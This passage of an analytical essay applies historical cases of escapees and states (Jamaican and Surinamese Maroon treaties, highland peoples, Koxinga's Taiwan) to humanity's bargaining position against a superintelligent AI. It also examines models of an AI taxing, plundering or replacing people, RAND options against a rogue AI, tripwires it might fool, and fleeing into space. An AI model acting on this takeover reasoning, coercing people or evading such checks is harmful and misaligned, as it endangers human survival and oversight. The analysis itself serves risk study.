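Whether a state pursues escapees depends partly on the resources pursuit would take, the danger that the escapees will return stronger or help someone else attack, and the example they set for people still under its control.

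Suppose some of the engineers have settled on an island. Recapturing them would gain the neighbor 20 units of value but use up 30, so it leaves them alone. Then the engineers who stayed behind start building boats. If the neighbor would lose 40 when they left, and recapturing the first group would deter them from leaving, an expedition is worth 20 + 40 − 30 = 30. The islanders can make it unprofitable again by agreeing to send newcomers back. They could also calm any fear the neighbor has of being attacked by giving up their guns, but an expedition would then take fewer resources.

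### Jamaica's treaties

Maroon communities were made up of people who had escaped slavery and their descendants. When England took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, people whom the Spanish had enslaved fought on from the mountains, and runaways from English plantations later formed communities there too. The fighting grew worse in the 1730s. *After the Treaties* (Sivapragasam, 2018) reports that the island's Assembly passed 44 laws against the Maroons between 1696 and 1734, and that some contemporaries put the cost of the war at over £200,000. Planters abandoned estates and worried that the Maroons would ally with Spain. Many enslaved people ran away to join the Maroons, including some of the men whom the militia had armed to fight them.

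In 1739 Governor Edward Trelawny sent Colonel John Guthrie against Cudjoe, leader of the western Maroons. Guthrie captured Cudjoe's town but couldn't catch its people, so he offered peace. Cudjoe admitted decades later that his people had been surrounded and starving, which the colonists didn't know at the time. Trelawny was at first willing to free Maroons born in the woods, but not those who had fled from an owner. Cudjoe held out, and Trelawny gave way. In the bargaining model, misjudging the other side's strength can cause a war, but here the colonists' misjudgment got the Maroons better terms.

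The treaty, as reproduced in The Eightfold Path's *Articles of Pacification with the Maroons of Trelawney Town*, gave Cudjoe's people freedom and 1,500 acres. They could sell their crops and hunt anywhere more than three miles from a settlement. In return, they had to help put down rebellions, defend the island against invasion and send back any future runaways who came to them. People who had joined in the previous two years could choose to return to their owners or stay with Cudjoe.

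The colony was giving up a few hundred people it had failed to catch, but it was much less willing to leave a refuge open to the roughly 100,000 people still enslaved on the island. The Assembly soon passed an act offering the Maroons ten shillings for each runaway they returned, according to A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*. The act also imposed a £500 penalty on anyone who seized a Maroon covered by the treaty. The penalty made the promise of freedom more believable, since some planters still had a legal claim to Cudjoe's followers.

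Other clauses made the Maroons easier to control. They had to let two white men live among them and clear wide roads from their town toward the neighboring parishes. The eastern Maroons made peace in 1740 on worse terms, because Cudjoe had already settled separately. They had to give up everyone who had joined them in the previous three years.

The National Library of Jamaica's *The Jamaican Maroons* says the treaties removed a major obstacle to slavery. The historian Trevor Burnard dates Jamaica's transformation into a prosperous security state from 1739, according to the Jamaica Observer (2023). But historians disagree about how well the Maroons kept runaways out of the mountains. Sivapragasam finds that the Maroons rarely hunted runaways before 1760, partly because planters were slow to pay them, and that new runaway communities survived in the mountains for years. Enslaved people could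 also still see from the Maroon towns that freedom was possible.

The Maroons were more effective against revolts. In 1760 over a thousand enslaved people, led by Tacky, rebelled. Maroons in both parts of the island demanded their back pay before they would fight, but then helped crush the revolt, and a Maroon officer shot and killed Tacky.

### Suriname's treaties

Maroons in the Dutch colony of Suriname raided plantations and took in the people enslaved there, according to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Map of the attack on the village of Buku*. After more than fifty years of fighting, the Dutch made peace with the Ndyuka in 1760, the Saramaka in 1762 and the Matawai in 1767. The Ndyuka and the Saramaka each numbered perhaps 2,500 to 3,000.

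The Dutch recognized the Ndyuka as free and let them keep their own system of justice. In exchange for goods, the Ndyuka had to hand over new runaways. According to the Amsterdam Museum, they also had to live at least ten hours by boat from the plantations. This put their villages out of sight of anyone who might want to join them.

The Saramaka treaty went into more detail about runaways. *The Saramaka Peace Treaty in Sranan* (Arends and van den Berg) translates the version that the Dutch read aloud in a local creole language, along with the Saramaka's replies. The Saramaka had to return everyone who had reached them since the peace talks began, and could never again keep a runaway. They had to return even runaways who said an owner had mistreated them. The colony would pay the Saramaka up to 50 guilders for each person and could then do whatever it liked with that person. The Saramaka swore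 that nobody had come to them since the talks began, which the Dutch probably had no easy way to check.

The treaty also required the runaways to show the Dutch all their villages and to ask permission before moving. Up to fifty people a year could come downriver to trade, but no more than ten could go on to the capital, where they had to be off the streets by eight at night. The runaways had to hand over four children of village leaders as hostages, so that the Dutch "shall be able to trust you too", while the Dutch gave goods but no hostages.

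The Saramaka promised to fight other Maroons if the Dutch asked them to, even ones who had already made peace. A promise like this makes escapees useful to the power they fled, which raises $B$, that power's gain from restraint. The leader Boni and his followers stayed at war with the colony and eventually retreated into French Guiana. Ndyuka fighters killed him in 1793.

In both colonies, the Maroons, who had already escaped, kept their freedom by helping to prevent others from escaping, which badly harmed the people still enslaved on plantations.

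### The deportation of 1796

Peace made the land around the largest Maroon town in Jamaica, by then called Trelawny Town, more attractive to planters. The nearby hills had ten settlements in 1776 and about sixty by 1790. The town's population also grew, from 276 around the time of the treaty to 655 in 1795. When the Maroons asked for more land in 1792, the Assembly refused.

In July 1795 a court had two Maroons from Trelawny Town flogged for shooting a planter's hogs. Runaways whom the Maroons had captured carried out the whipping, and the town was furious. Several planters wanted to calm things down, and one offered to sell the Maroons some of his land. But the new governor, Lord Balcarres, feared that the revolution in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was spreading to Jamaica, though he had little evidence that it had influenced Trelawny Town. He jailed Maroons who came to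 negotiate, and war followed.

The Maroons killed 65 soldiers in the first two weeks. Sivapragasam estimates from population records that only about 16 Maroons died in the whole war. They still lost, because troops kept them from water and destroyed their crops. They had also come to depend on the colony for ammunition since 1739, and the colony now cut off the supply. Another Maroon town, Accompong, fought on the government's side and gained the sole right to hunt runaways in the west. When the army brought in hunting dogs from Cuba, the Trelawny Maroons began to surrender.

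They surrendered on an oath from the British commander, George Walpole, that the colony would not send them off the island. On December 28 Balcarres added the condition that they all come in by New Year's Day. Only a handful met the deadline, and Balcarres used the delay as a reason not to keep Walpole's promise. The Assembly voted 21 to 13 to deport them. Ships took nearly 600 people to Nova Scotia in 1796, and most of the survivors went on to Sierra Leone in 1800. Walpole refused the Assembly's gift of a sword and resigned.

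The treaty had protected Trelawny Town for 56 years. But a state that tolerates a runaway community because it is hard to pursue may stop tolerating it when pursuit gets easier, and the treaty's clauses about roads and resident officials had helped make pursuit easier. The other Maroon towns remained, and some still exist.

### Hills that were hard to tax

The Maroons negotiated their freedom, but other peoples may have kept theirs mainly by being unprofitable to rule. The anthropologist James C. Scott argues this in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) about the peoples of the highlands that run from Vietnam to northeastern India, where about 100 million people from many minority groups live. Scott thinks many of them descend from people who fled the valley states over some two thousand years to escape taxes, forced labor, military service and slavery. Valley peoples have often seen them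 instead as primitive tribes that civilization had not yet reached.

Much of his argument is about crops. Irrigated rice ripens above ground, in a fixed place and all at roughly the same time, so a tax collector only has to arrive at harvest. Hill farmers cleared a patch of forest, planted a mixture of crops and moved on after a few years. Some grew roots such as cassava, which can stay in the ground for up to two years until needed. Soldiers would have to find a cassava crop and dig it up to seize it. Small groups could also split up and leave when soldiers approached.

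In the deterrence inequality, this way of life lowered the prize, $V$, and raised the resources needed to seize it, $k$. The hill peoples didn't need anyone to believe a threat because, like the Scythians, they already had little to capture. This protection required them to live with less wealth that others could easily take.

The historian Victor Lieberman doubts that flight explains as much as Scott claims. He thinks Scott's evidence is thin, particularly because Scott used no Burmese-language sources, and that Scott overrates how much valley states depended on controlling people. He also points out that highlanders in Borneo farmed in much the same way with no predatory valley state to flee. People may have adopted shifting cultivation just because it suits steep, forested land. If so, many hill peoples may never have fled a state, and the highlands are weaker evidence about how states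 treat people who do. They would still be evidence that difficult terrain can keep a state out.

Scott says his account stops applying soon after the Second World War. Roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments reach the hills easily, and several governments moved lowland settlers there. A refuge that had lasted for centuries mostly disappeared within a few decades, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hide from an AI in remote areas.

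### Where the defeated could not leave

If the chance to leave protects people from rulers, states should have formed first where leaving was hard. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed this in 1970, in what is known as *circumscription theory*. He argued that the Amazon basin had plenty of forest, so a village that lost a war could move away and start again, while farmers on the coast of Peru lived in narrow valleys between mountains, desert and sea. As the population in these valleys grew, villages fought over land. The losers had nowhere else to farm, so they stayed and paid tribute to the winners, and repeated conquests built chiefdoms and eventually states.

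The theory fits some of the earliest states well, especially Egypt, where desert hems in the Nile valley. It fits others less well. The plains of northern China had no such barriers, and in the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico a state seems to have formed while the land could still have fed many more people. In some crowded valleys of the New Guinea highlands, people fought constantly without forming states.

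Carneiro answered some of these cases by arguing that hostile neighbors could trap people as effectively as a desert, and that people might stay for an unusually rich resource even when they could leave. Both additions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to disprove, because a researcher can find neighbors or good land almost anywhere. Being trapped probably helped some early rulers, though it was neither necessary nor enough for a state to form.

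The theory also suggests that being able to leave can help people who never do, because a chief whose subjects can walk away has to let them keep enough to make staying worthwhile. The Maroon treaties took some of this protection away from people on the plantations.

### Escapees with a navy

Zheng Chenggong, known in the West as Koxinga, commanded a fleet loyal to China's fallen Ming dynasty. In 1659 he attacked Nanjing, one of the largest cities held by the new Qing dynasty, and lost. He then crossed to Taiwan and drove out the Dutch, who surrendered their fort there in February 1662. He died a few months later, but his family went on ruling part of the island.

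The Qing lacked a navy that could easily follow Koxinga, so they tried to starve his forces of trade and supplies. From 1661 they ordered people along much of China's coast to move inland, often by 15 kilometers or more. Soldiers burned the empty villages, and many of the displaced people died. The stronger side thus destroyed its own territory and ruined the lives of a great many of its subjects to weaken a small rival.

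The two sides also negotiated. In 1669 the Qing offered to let Koxinga's son, Zheng Jing, stay on Taiwan if he submitted and his people adopted the shaved forehead and braid that the Qing required of Chinese men. He asked for the same status as Korea, which paid tribute but kept its own customs. The court refused because it regarded Korea as a foreign country and Zheng as Chinese. An independent Chinese government on Taiwan would have shown the emperor's other subjects that they didn't have to submit either.

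Zheng Jing then proved dangerous by joining a huge rebellion in southern China in 1674 and taking back part of the coast. The Qing had defeated the rebels by 1681, when Zheng died and left his family divided. In July 1683 the Qing admiral Shi Lang, who had once served Koxinga, sailed with 238 ships and about 21,000 men. He destroyed the Zheng fleet at the Penghu islands, killing about 12,000 men, and Koxinga's grandson surrendered in September.

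Unlike Jamaica's Maroons, who had offered to help the government they fled, the Zhengs had tried to overthrow theirs. The Qing seem to have cared much more about removing this threat than about owning Taiwan. After the victory, some officials wanted to abandon the island and bring its Chinese settlers home. Shi Lang persuaded the emperor to keep it, arguing that otherwise the Dutch might return or pirates use it as a base.

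## What humans could withhold or destroy against an AI

Jamaica's planters and China's emperors wanted people who would work, pay taxes or at least obey. An AI might need people too at first, to run its power stations or mine its metals, and those people could then bargain by refusing to work. This is also a form of denial, and it doesn't require destroying anything.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) examines how much protection people might get from being able to withhold or destroy what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc that people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

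While people still have the power to punish the AI, they can take back stolen zinc and either fine the AI or limit its electricity and computing power. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it would rather trade than be caught. Thompson works backward from the last decision and finds that the AI will trade if people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. This threat is easier to believe than the factory owner's because people who carry it out get their zinc back. But people will ignore thefts too small to be worth punishing, so a careful AI could take a lot through many small thefts.

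Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If the AI steals everything, people will move some of their production to a rival's territory, so it may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that they stay. The threat of leaving works only if the rival would take less than the first AI. Thompson assumes that it would, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is kinder. People must also be able to leave, and the AIs must not agree to send them back, as the Maroons agreed to do with runaways.

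### Taxes instead of plunder

If one AI controls everything, people have nowhere else to go. For this case, Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through takes all he can, but one who controls a territory and plans to stay has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, because he gets more in the long run by taxing them.

Let $S$ be what the AI gets by plundering people once, $T$ what it can take each year as a tax, and $s$ what it gets each year after plundering them. These are Thompson's symbols, so $S$ here is not the security gain from the deterrence inequality. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the AI's patience, meaning how much it values one unit next year compared with one unit now. Taxing people forever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$ to it, while plundering them is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. It will therefore tax them if

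$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$$

The left side reflects the output the AI would lose later, and the right side is the extra it would get this year by plundering. If $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, then $\delta$ must be at least 0.67. An AI with $\delta = 0.9$ values taxing people at 400 and plundering them at 190. At $\delta = 0.5$, the values are 80 and 110, so it plunders. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim, if $T$ is what it skims and $s$ is what it can still take after people flee.

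Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some AI safety researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with that outlook would be more inclined to plunder.

Even an AI that cares about the distant future may act impatiently if it expects to lose its territory. With the numbers above, an AI whose patience would otherwise be 0.99 should plunder if the chance of losing its human subjects to a rival seems higher than about one in three each year. So rivals may endanger people who can't flee, even though they can protect those who can.

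Taxation could also be very bad for the people taxed. Thompson accepts that it might amount to slavery, and argues that a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. But raising output would give the AI no reason to feed anyone too old or too ill to work.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Their victims could keep very little on hand, which left the bandits with nothing worth stealing. A bandit who wanted more had to pay for goods first and collect them later.

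People facing the AI can similarly choose between producing a large surplus of zinc and producing only enough for themselves. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there isn't, the AI can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. It pays if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}$$

where $E$ is what it gains from the trade, $I$ is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and $\beta$ is how much it values a delivery later compared with one now. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, $\beta$ has to be at least 0.6.

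The threat not to produce is easy to believe because people lose nothing by carrying it out. They would gain nothing by mining zinc that will be stolen. Scott's hill farmers protected themselves in much the same way by leaving their cassava in the ground.

An AI has more options than the model allows, though. It could pay people in advance and later take back both the payment and the zinc, so they would be wise to ask for something it can't take back, such as medical treatment. It could also threaten to kill anyone who refuses to work, and then, like a slave owner, it wouldn't have to pay in advance for a harvest that doesn't exist yet. The model also counts only what people have produced, not the land they live on. An AI that wanted the land would not just ignore them.

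### Could the AI replace people?

In the tax model, the AI loses by plundering because output falls and never recovers. This is a fair assumption if only people can work the mines, but the AI may be able to use machines instead. Suppose it removes the people, spends $K$ in the first year on replacements, and then earns $R$ every year from the mines and from the land people used to occupy. Leaving out anything it seizes at the start, this is worth

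$$-K + \frac{\delta R}{1-\delta}$$

If $R$ is no greater than $T$, replacing people never pays. If $R$ is greater, taxing them is the better choice only when

$$\delta \le \frac{T+K}{R+K}$$

The inequality is now reversed, so a patient AI is the dangerous kind. Suppose the tax brings in 40 a year and replacements would bring in 60.

| Cost of replacing people, $K$ | Highest patience at which the AI still prefers to tax them |
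|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.88 |

An AI with a patience of 0.95 would keep people on if replacing them cost 500 but not if it cost 100. Thompson says the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. But if replacing people cost little enough, an AI's patience could lead it to the same outcome.

Thompson replies to this in a footnote, using the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at mining zinc, its computing power may be worth much more when it designs spacecraft, so it should leave the mining to them. Suppose the AI can produce either 10 kilograms of zinc or 100 spacecraft parts in an hour, while a miner can produce either 1 kilogram or 1 part. The AI then gives up 10 parts for each kilogram it mines. If it instead trades the miner 5 parts for a kilogram, it ends up with 5 more parts than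 if it had mined the zinc itself, and the miner gets 5 parts for an hour's work instead of 1.

But the miner uses land and electricity. If the AI could use them to make 20 more parts an hour, it would gain more by getting rid of him than by trading with him.

 

A comment in the online discussion *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that comparative advantage shows only that neither side needs to lose by trading, compared with having no dealings at all. One side might still gain more by killing the other and seizing his property. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

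Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, however, predicts that computing power will stay scarce, because chips are approaching physical limits and demand for them keeps rising. It estimates that transistors could become at most about 140 times denser, but that figure compares lengths. Shrinking transistors by that factor in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip of the same size. Even if computing power stays scarce, people may not be safer, because the scarcity would come partly from a lack of land and electricity, and people use a lot of both.

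*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. It argues in part that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things other people make. That may be a good reason for optimism about wages, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has taken over.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit harms such as pollution. He says the worse the harm, the stronger their incentive to pay. But however strong their incentive, people facing extinction could own nothing the AI wants except land and energy, which it could take.

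### How long would an AI need people?

Today's AIs couldn't keep running without people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone early on would also destroy itself. Power stations need repairs and spare parts. The chips that AIs run on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a worldwide supply chain, much of which depends on skills that engineers have never written down. An AI might believe it could do all this itself, but acting on that belief without testing it would put its own survival at risk.

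This protection doesn't depend on a trigger or on anyone's willingness to carry out a threat, because an AI that killed the engineers it needs would lose their repair work. Like a dead man's switch, however, it gives the AI a reason not to kill everyone but not a reason to leave people in charge. AI Impacts considers whether an AI would enslave or persuade the workers it needs, and replies that controlling so many people in so many countries would be hard. That is probably true today, but control gets easier as the number of necessary workers falls.

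A critical comment on the AI Impacts post says the post overlooks obvious ways for an AI to ease these problems, such as stockpiling chips and spare parts, or running fewer copies of itself to make the hardware last.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to run the mines, chip factories and power stations. In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, though the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees.

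*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Lee. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks it may never happen.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology takes longer to develop than software. A humanoid robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on many of the skills needed because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

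The robots now in use are a long way from replacing the workforce, though estimates of their number vary widely. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports the research firm IDC's estimate that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 70 percent went to places like laboratories, schools and exhibitions. TechNode (2026), in *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, puts the total at about 19,100, with more than 70 percent going to industrial and commercial uses. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000.

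Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses keep today's AIs running. Factories also had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the industry federation IFR (2026), but Lee points out that these robots usually need a person nearby to load or repair them.

The gap could close quickly if growth continues. IDC expects shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, up from about 50,000 in 2026, so shipments would roughly double each year. If the doubling continued, the total shipped would pass ten million in 2033, within Cotra's ten years. Tesla is aiming for much faster growth. Elon Musk said in October that it would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Musk's timetables have often slipped, and the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to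 use humanoids for regular production work in factories and supply chains through 2028. Ten million robots also wouldn't replace ten million people unless they could do the same jobs and keep working.

People could lose their bargaining power well before an AI can do without human workers entirely. Cotra says that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could get by with a few who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides. A strike by power station workers is a serious threat if the AI needs all of them, but much less serious if it needs only one in a hundred and can pay that worker very well.

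In the replacement model, better robots raise $R$ and lower $K$, so an AI that is content to tax people now may prefer to remove them later. Until then, it would have good reason to cooperate. AI Impacts hopes that people would notice an AI preparing to manage without them, since running a chip factory is harder to hide than a lie. But if companies automate chip factories to save money, as Cotra expects, the preparations will look like ordinary business.

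People could try to stay necessary, for example by designing data centers that can't run without human workers. But each company would have a reason to cheat, because a data center that needs fewer workers is cheaper. Cotra thinks there may also be a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. That would be dangerous, because people might refuse to work, believing the AI couldn't survive without them, while the AI believed it could.

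### Destroying what the AI runs on

If people could no longer withhold anything important, they might still be able to wreck the AI's equipment. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, examines three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to hunt down the rogue AI.

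Vermeer finds serious problems with all of them. Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do to modern equipment, but it could cripple infrastructure that people need and might set off a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would badly disrupt society and would probably be incomplete, because the network has so many redundant connections. The hunting tools are speculative and might themselves get out of control. He concludes that existing methods are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation matters most.

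*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior advisers to the US president during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many said that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They also favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A threat to retaliate is weaker if the AI thinks people might retaliate against someone else.

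These findings are less decisive about deterrence, which Vermeer deliberately leaves out. He asks whether people could stop an AI that is already attacking them. Destruction that set an AI back several years might not stop an attack, yet the threat of it might be enough to make the AI prefer peace. But people would suffer from the destruction too, probably sooner than the AI, since they need electricity to pump water and keep food cold. An AI might reasonably doubt that they would carry out the threat unless they expected to die anyway.

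Barnett's critics doubt that people could destroy enough to deter an AI. One argues that even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage to make exterminating people as bad for the AI as leaving them the resources they need. The critic gives no calculation and assumes the AI is already so widely distributed that nobody can switch it off. Still, the argument has a sensible basis. People can wreck a chip factory, but they can't do much to sunlight or iron ore in the ground, just as Iraq's fires left most of Kuwait's oil where it was. An AI that could quickly turn raw materials into new factories would lose only the time it takes to rebuild.

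Losing that time could still be fatal to the AI. If AI Impacts is right that chips wear out in about five to seven years, and Lee is right that restarting the chip industry without its experts could take decades, an AI that lost both the factories and the experts might run out of working chips before it could make more. It would then lose everything it hoped to achieve, so even a fairly small chance of this might deter it. If it could rebuild the factories in two years, or had a large enough stockpile, it would only be delayed. The damage people can threaten therefore depends heavily on the same skills that determine whether the AI needs them. As the AI gains those skills, threats to withhold help and threats to destroy are both likely to weaken.

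### Tripwires in space and messages to aliens

Some proposals try to make a disarming strike harder by putting the means of punishment where the AI can't easily reach it. One would station a few astronauts on an asteroid, out of regular contact with Earth. If they saw the lights on Earth go out, they would launch a swarm of self-replicating machines, which don't currently exist, to stop whatever the AI was doing.

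An AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably deal with an asteroid as well. It could also fool the astronauts by imitating the few signs of human life they could watch for from so far away, such as city lights. More outposts watching for more signs would be harder to fool, but they would also be more likely to mistake a power failure or an ordinary war for the end of humanity, and then to kill everyone by sending the asteroid.

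A stranger idea is to threaten to broadcast a message into deep space if the AI turned on people. The message would ask any aliens who met an expanding intelligence from Earth to destroy it. A similar threat works in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels because their universe is full of frightened civilizations that attack anyone they find, but people have no evidence that ours is like that.

Its proposer admits that the odds are tiny but argues that the AI would still take them into account, because sparing people would cost it almost nothing. The proposal's own illustrative numbers don't support this. They give a chance of 1 in 100 million that another superintelligence exists, and 1 in a billion that it would act on the message. Together these make

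$$q = 10^{-8} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-17}$$

Under another assumption in the same proposal, the AI would lose about $10^{-11}$ of what it hopes to achieve in space by giving everyone a wonderful life. Even if the aliens would destroy everything the AI had, its expected loss from defying them would be a million times smaller, so an AI that simply compared the two losses would ignore the threat.

All these numbers are invented, and different ones could give the opposite answer. The proposal has other problems. An AI taking over galaxies would be hard to miss, so aliens able to stop it would probably notice it without a message. They might also destroy humans too. Because nobody can call back a radio signal, people would lose their leverage as soon as they sent it. The AI would also have a strong reason to seize the transmitters before they could send it.

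### Can anyone deter a rogue AI?

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control. All three work or have worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary who can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have those incentives. Once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy, even military force may not affect it.

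This argument's claim about incentives is weaker than its claim about force. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, so it has something to lose, and an AI clever enough to take over a country should be able to recognize a threat and work out what it would lose. It might refuse to give in as a matter of policy, but that wouldn't mean it was unable to respond. The claim about force applies mainly after the AI has secured its own supplies. For now, it would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run.

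Generous and colleagues recommend closer monitoring, teams and resources prepared in advance, and more secrecy. They point out that AIs learn from public discussions of how to counter them, so these discussions can reveal people's plans to an adversary. Secrecy would make it harder for an AI to disarm people, but a plan can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it. People would have to tell the AI what they were prepared to destroy while hiding how they would do it, and the AI would have to believe them.

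## Fleeing into space from an expanding AI

People who can neither beat nor deter an AI might try to leave. Elon Musk once told DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that a colony on Mars would let people escape dangers on Earth. According to a New York Times account retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis answered that this would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them and destroy them there too. In investor Peter Thiel's version, reported by UnHerd (2025), Hassabis said his own AI would be able to follow Musk. Musk fell silent in both versions. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and an AI that could use one to break into the colony's computers wouldn't need a spacecraft.

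### How far a head start goes

Escapees could aim for another star instead. Suppose their ship travels at speed $u$, and $T$ years later the AI sends a faster machine after it at speed $v$. The machine catches the ship at the distance $d$ where the ship's travel time equals the machine's travel time plus the head start:

$$\frac{d}{u} = T + \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{uvT}{v-u}$$

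The table gives speeds as fractions of the speed of light, for a head start of ten years.

| Ship's speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance at which the pursuer catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10 light-years |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 99 light-years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,100 light-years |

Today's spacecraft are too slow to get far. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and is about one light-day away, so a pursuer traveling at 99 percent of light speed could catch it in about a day.

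These distances are for a ship that never stops. If the escapees settle somewhere at distance $d$ before the pursuer catches them, it arrives

$$T - d\left(\frac{1}{u} - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

years after they do. However far they go, they never get more than $T$ years alone, and every extra light-year of travel shortens that time slightly. With the speeds in the last row, escapees who settled 100 light-years away would have about nine years before the pursuer arrived.

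The AI would probably have the faster ships. According to Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a group with more resources wins an open race because it can use more energy to send a probe of the same mass to the same place. Leaving first may not help a poorer group much. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light-years away. Its rival starts with a quarter of the resources and would take 361 years if it left without gathering more. If it first spends some years gathering matter and energy nearby, it can get there in 214. An AI that stayed behind with the whole solar system would be much better placed than this rival.

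Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume technology that nobody has built, though they think it is compatible with known physics. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would supply energy for more mining, so the job would take only about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers for the probes. Each probe would carry a 30-gram payload that could copy itself on arrival. The table shows three probe designs, which differ in the rocket used to slow down, and counts only bright galaxies.

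| Rocket | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure of their assumptions about the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 percent of light speed, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so their plan includes 40 probes for each galaxy to make sure one arrives.

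People trying to leave before the AI took over would have no such swarm. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and launching one of the fission probes, with its 30-gram payload, would take all of that power for two and a half years. Armstrong and Sandberg think a ship for human couples would weigh thousands of tons. Launching even a 500-ton payload, scaled up from the same design, would take more than 40 million years of humanity's present energy use.

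Very small escapees would have a better chance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if human brains could ever be run as computer programs, a gram of suitably arranged diamond could store the population of Britain. Many people wouldn't count this as escaping, and the probe would still need a machine at its destination that could build computers to run the stored minds.

### The edge of the reachable universe

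Escapees could in principle get away for good, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. Each year that departure is delayed brings the limit about one light-year closer and puts about three more galaxies out of reach.

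If the escapees travelled at the speed of light and left ten years before an equally fast pursuer, they would be safe forever only in the outermost ten light-years of the region they could reach. The pursuer could eventually reach the rest. That outer shell would contain, on average, about 30 of the region's 20 billion galaxies.

Even this refuge disappears if the pursuer is slightly faster. Ord shows that the farthest a ship can get is proportional to its speed, provided it maintains that speed. Escapees at 0.99 of light speed could get 16.3 billion light-years away, but a pursuer at 0.999 could get nearly 16.5 billion. The escapees would need a head start of about 150 million years to settle beyond its reach. With only a ten-year head start, they would have to match the pursuer's speed to within about one part in 1.6 billion.

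Keeping up speed is also harder for escapees than for the AI. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting ship. Sandberg reports that a ship launched at half the speed of light would get about 4 billion light-years away if it coasted, but 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to get back up to speed. An AI could make these stops at galaxies it already held, whereas escapees would risk finding the AI wherever they stopped.

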